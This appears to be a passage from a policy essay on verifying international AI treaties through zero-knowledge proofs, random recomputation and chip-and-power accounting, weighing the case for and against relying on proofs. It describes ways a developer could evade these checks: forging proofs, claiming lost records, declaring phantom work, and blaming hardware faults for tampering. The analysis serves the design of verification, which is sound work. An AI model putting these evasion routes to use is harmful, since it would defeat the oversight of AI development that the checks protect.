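If developers keep the data they committed to, they can prove old claims again after a repair. The weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up about 810 GB, so saving them at every step of the 100-step window that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose would take 81 TB. Saving them for a million steps would take 810,000 TB. Developers could instead save occasional checkpoints and replay the steps between them, but they would need to record everything that affects the rounding. Proving old answers again would also be slow. Xia and colleagues cite a prover that handles 86 to 174 tokens a minute on one machine, which would need about 2.2 to 4.4 years to prove a million answers of 200 tokens each.

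A developer who had cheated would probably claim to have lost the data. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and the same rule could cover missing records. Extending the rule this way would sometimes punish honest parties who really had lost their records. The stored weights would also attract spies.

Random recomputation avoids circuits but requires a facility that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that rerunning a small section of a training run in such a facility is one to six years away. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes using untrusted machines for the heavy computation. The verifier withholds the claimed result from the machine that repeats the calculation, so a corrupted machine has no answer to copy. A simpler device that the verifier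 trusts then compares the results. Detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun remains a problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

The verifier could also require the developer to support three proof systems and pick one at random for each audit, after the developer has committed to its records. A cheat who can forge proofs in only one system would have about a 1 in 59,000 chance of passing ten audits. Each audit still needs only one proof, but someone has to write and maintain three sets of circuits. The benefit shrinks if the systems share a mistake, as the six that Sheoran and Wik examined did. If the verifier picked a system the cheat couldn't forge proofs in, the cheat could also claim that the prover had crashed, which would be plausible given how many completeness bugs researchers have found.

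Counts of chips and power could serve as a turnstile, limiting hidden work in a known data centre without revealing what the work is for. In one of the verification layers Baker and colleagues describe, sensors estimate how much computing a data centre does, and verifiers check that the declared work adds up to that total. If 10,000 chips run for 30 days and the declared jobs explain 96% of the work, then 12,000 chip-days are unexplained, enough to run 400 chips all month. This method requires sensors, tamper-proof enclosures, and better estimates of how much power a given job should use.

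Zcash's turnstile adds up public amounts, whereas this one would depend on declarations that the proofs are supposed to confirm. A developer who could forge proofs could declare harmless work that never happened and use the chips for something else, and the total would still balance. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want an independent device on the network partly to catch such phantom computations, but the device can't monitor traffic between chips inside one machine.

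Published specifications and machine-checked proofs would reduce the number of flaws. The eight precompiles in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design look manageable to verify, although they currently need separate versions for different kinds of GPU, which round numbers differently. Verifying the zkVM is a much larger job. Balan and colleagues noted in 2025 that zero-knowledge proofs had no widely adopted standard, so negotiators would have had no agreed text to build on.

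Finally, the parties need rules for what to do when someone discovers a flaw. Zcash's developers hid the cause of the Orchard flaw until they had a repair ready. A treaty body would find that difficult, because the states that have to approve a repair are the ones that might exploit the flaw. The body could suspend all proofs, rely on recomputation for a while, and set a deadline for proving recent claims again. The rules also need to settle who can approve a repair, because a cheat could block it if every state had a veto, and a state that could act alone could install a verifier that rejected its rival's honest proofs.

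Those rules also have to allow for honest failures. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that hardware faults would silently corrupt roughly 100 to 1,000 calculations in a training run for a 405-billion-parameter model. A treaty that treats every mismatch as cheating will soon collapse, but excusing them all would let a cheat pass off tampering as hardware faults. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* calls for a procedure, agreed in advance, that always ends with a finding of either technical error or malice.

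### The case for relying on proofs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue for proofs partly because secure hardware has weaknesses. They estimate that special verification chips would take six to ten years to develop and deploy, and the existing technology belongs to a few companies that rival states may not trust. The draft *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* treats proofs as a second choice until they mature, but it describes an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the impurities added during manufacturing. The change was nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. It adds that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

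Inspection has failed in other ways. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that no state has ever invoked the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for challenge inspections. In the nuclear test-ban talks, according to an article in War on the Rocks, each side proposed a number of inspections based on a political judgement about how much uncertainty it could accept. The treaty they signed did not ban underground tests, which most needed intrusive verification.

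Proofs could spare both sides some of that intrusion. An article in Lawfare argues that such privacy-preserving techniques would let the United States and China check each other's compliance without giving up secrets. Proof software is also open to public review, and developers can fix it quickly. Zcash's developers repaired Orchard within days, whereas Baker and colleagues warn that insecure AI chips may need replacing.

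A verifier doesn't have to check every answer. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* considers a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day with a 13-billion-parameter model. At zkLLM's reported speed, 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen answers a day. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the answers broke the rules. That still allows nearly five million violations a day, but it rules out widespread cheating with relatively few GPUs.

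### The case against

The 95% figure assumes that false answers fail the check, and no developer can yet show this for a complete zkVM. Expert reviews missed Orchard's flaw, and AI proving software has had less scrutiny. The companies or states using it would also have more resources than a typical thief. If one of them found a flaw, it could back false claims with valid-looking proofs, and officials who trusted those proofs might see no reason to send inspectors.

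Ansari is also sceptical that zero-knowledge proofs of inference are ready. The paper puts them in a category that needs roughly five to ten years of further research, and reports that none of the four providers it examined offered them. It rates the proofs inadequate in all three adversary cases to which they apply.

Being able to repair a flaw quickly answers only part of this objection, because the repair doesn't undo what happened while the flaw was secret. A regulator who discovers that a company submitted false proofs can fine it and withdraw approval for its model, but a state that learns four years late that a rival trained a forbidden model has no comparable remedy. The case for relying on proofs is therefore stronger for domestic audits than for treaties. In both settings, it is stronger when recomputation or a whistleblower could expose the same lie.
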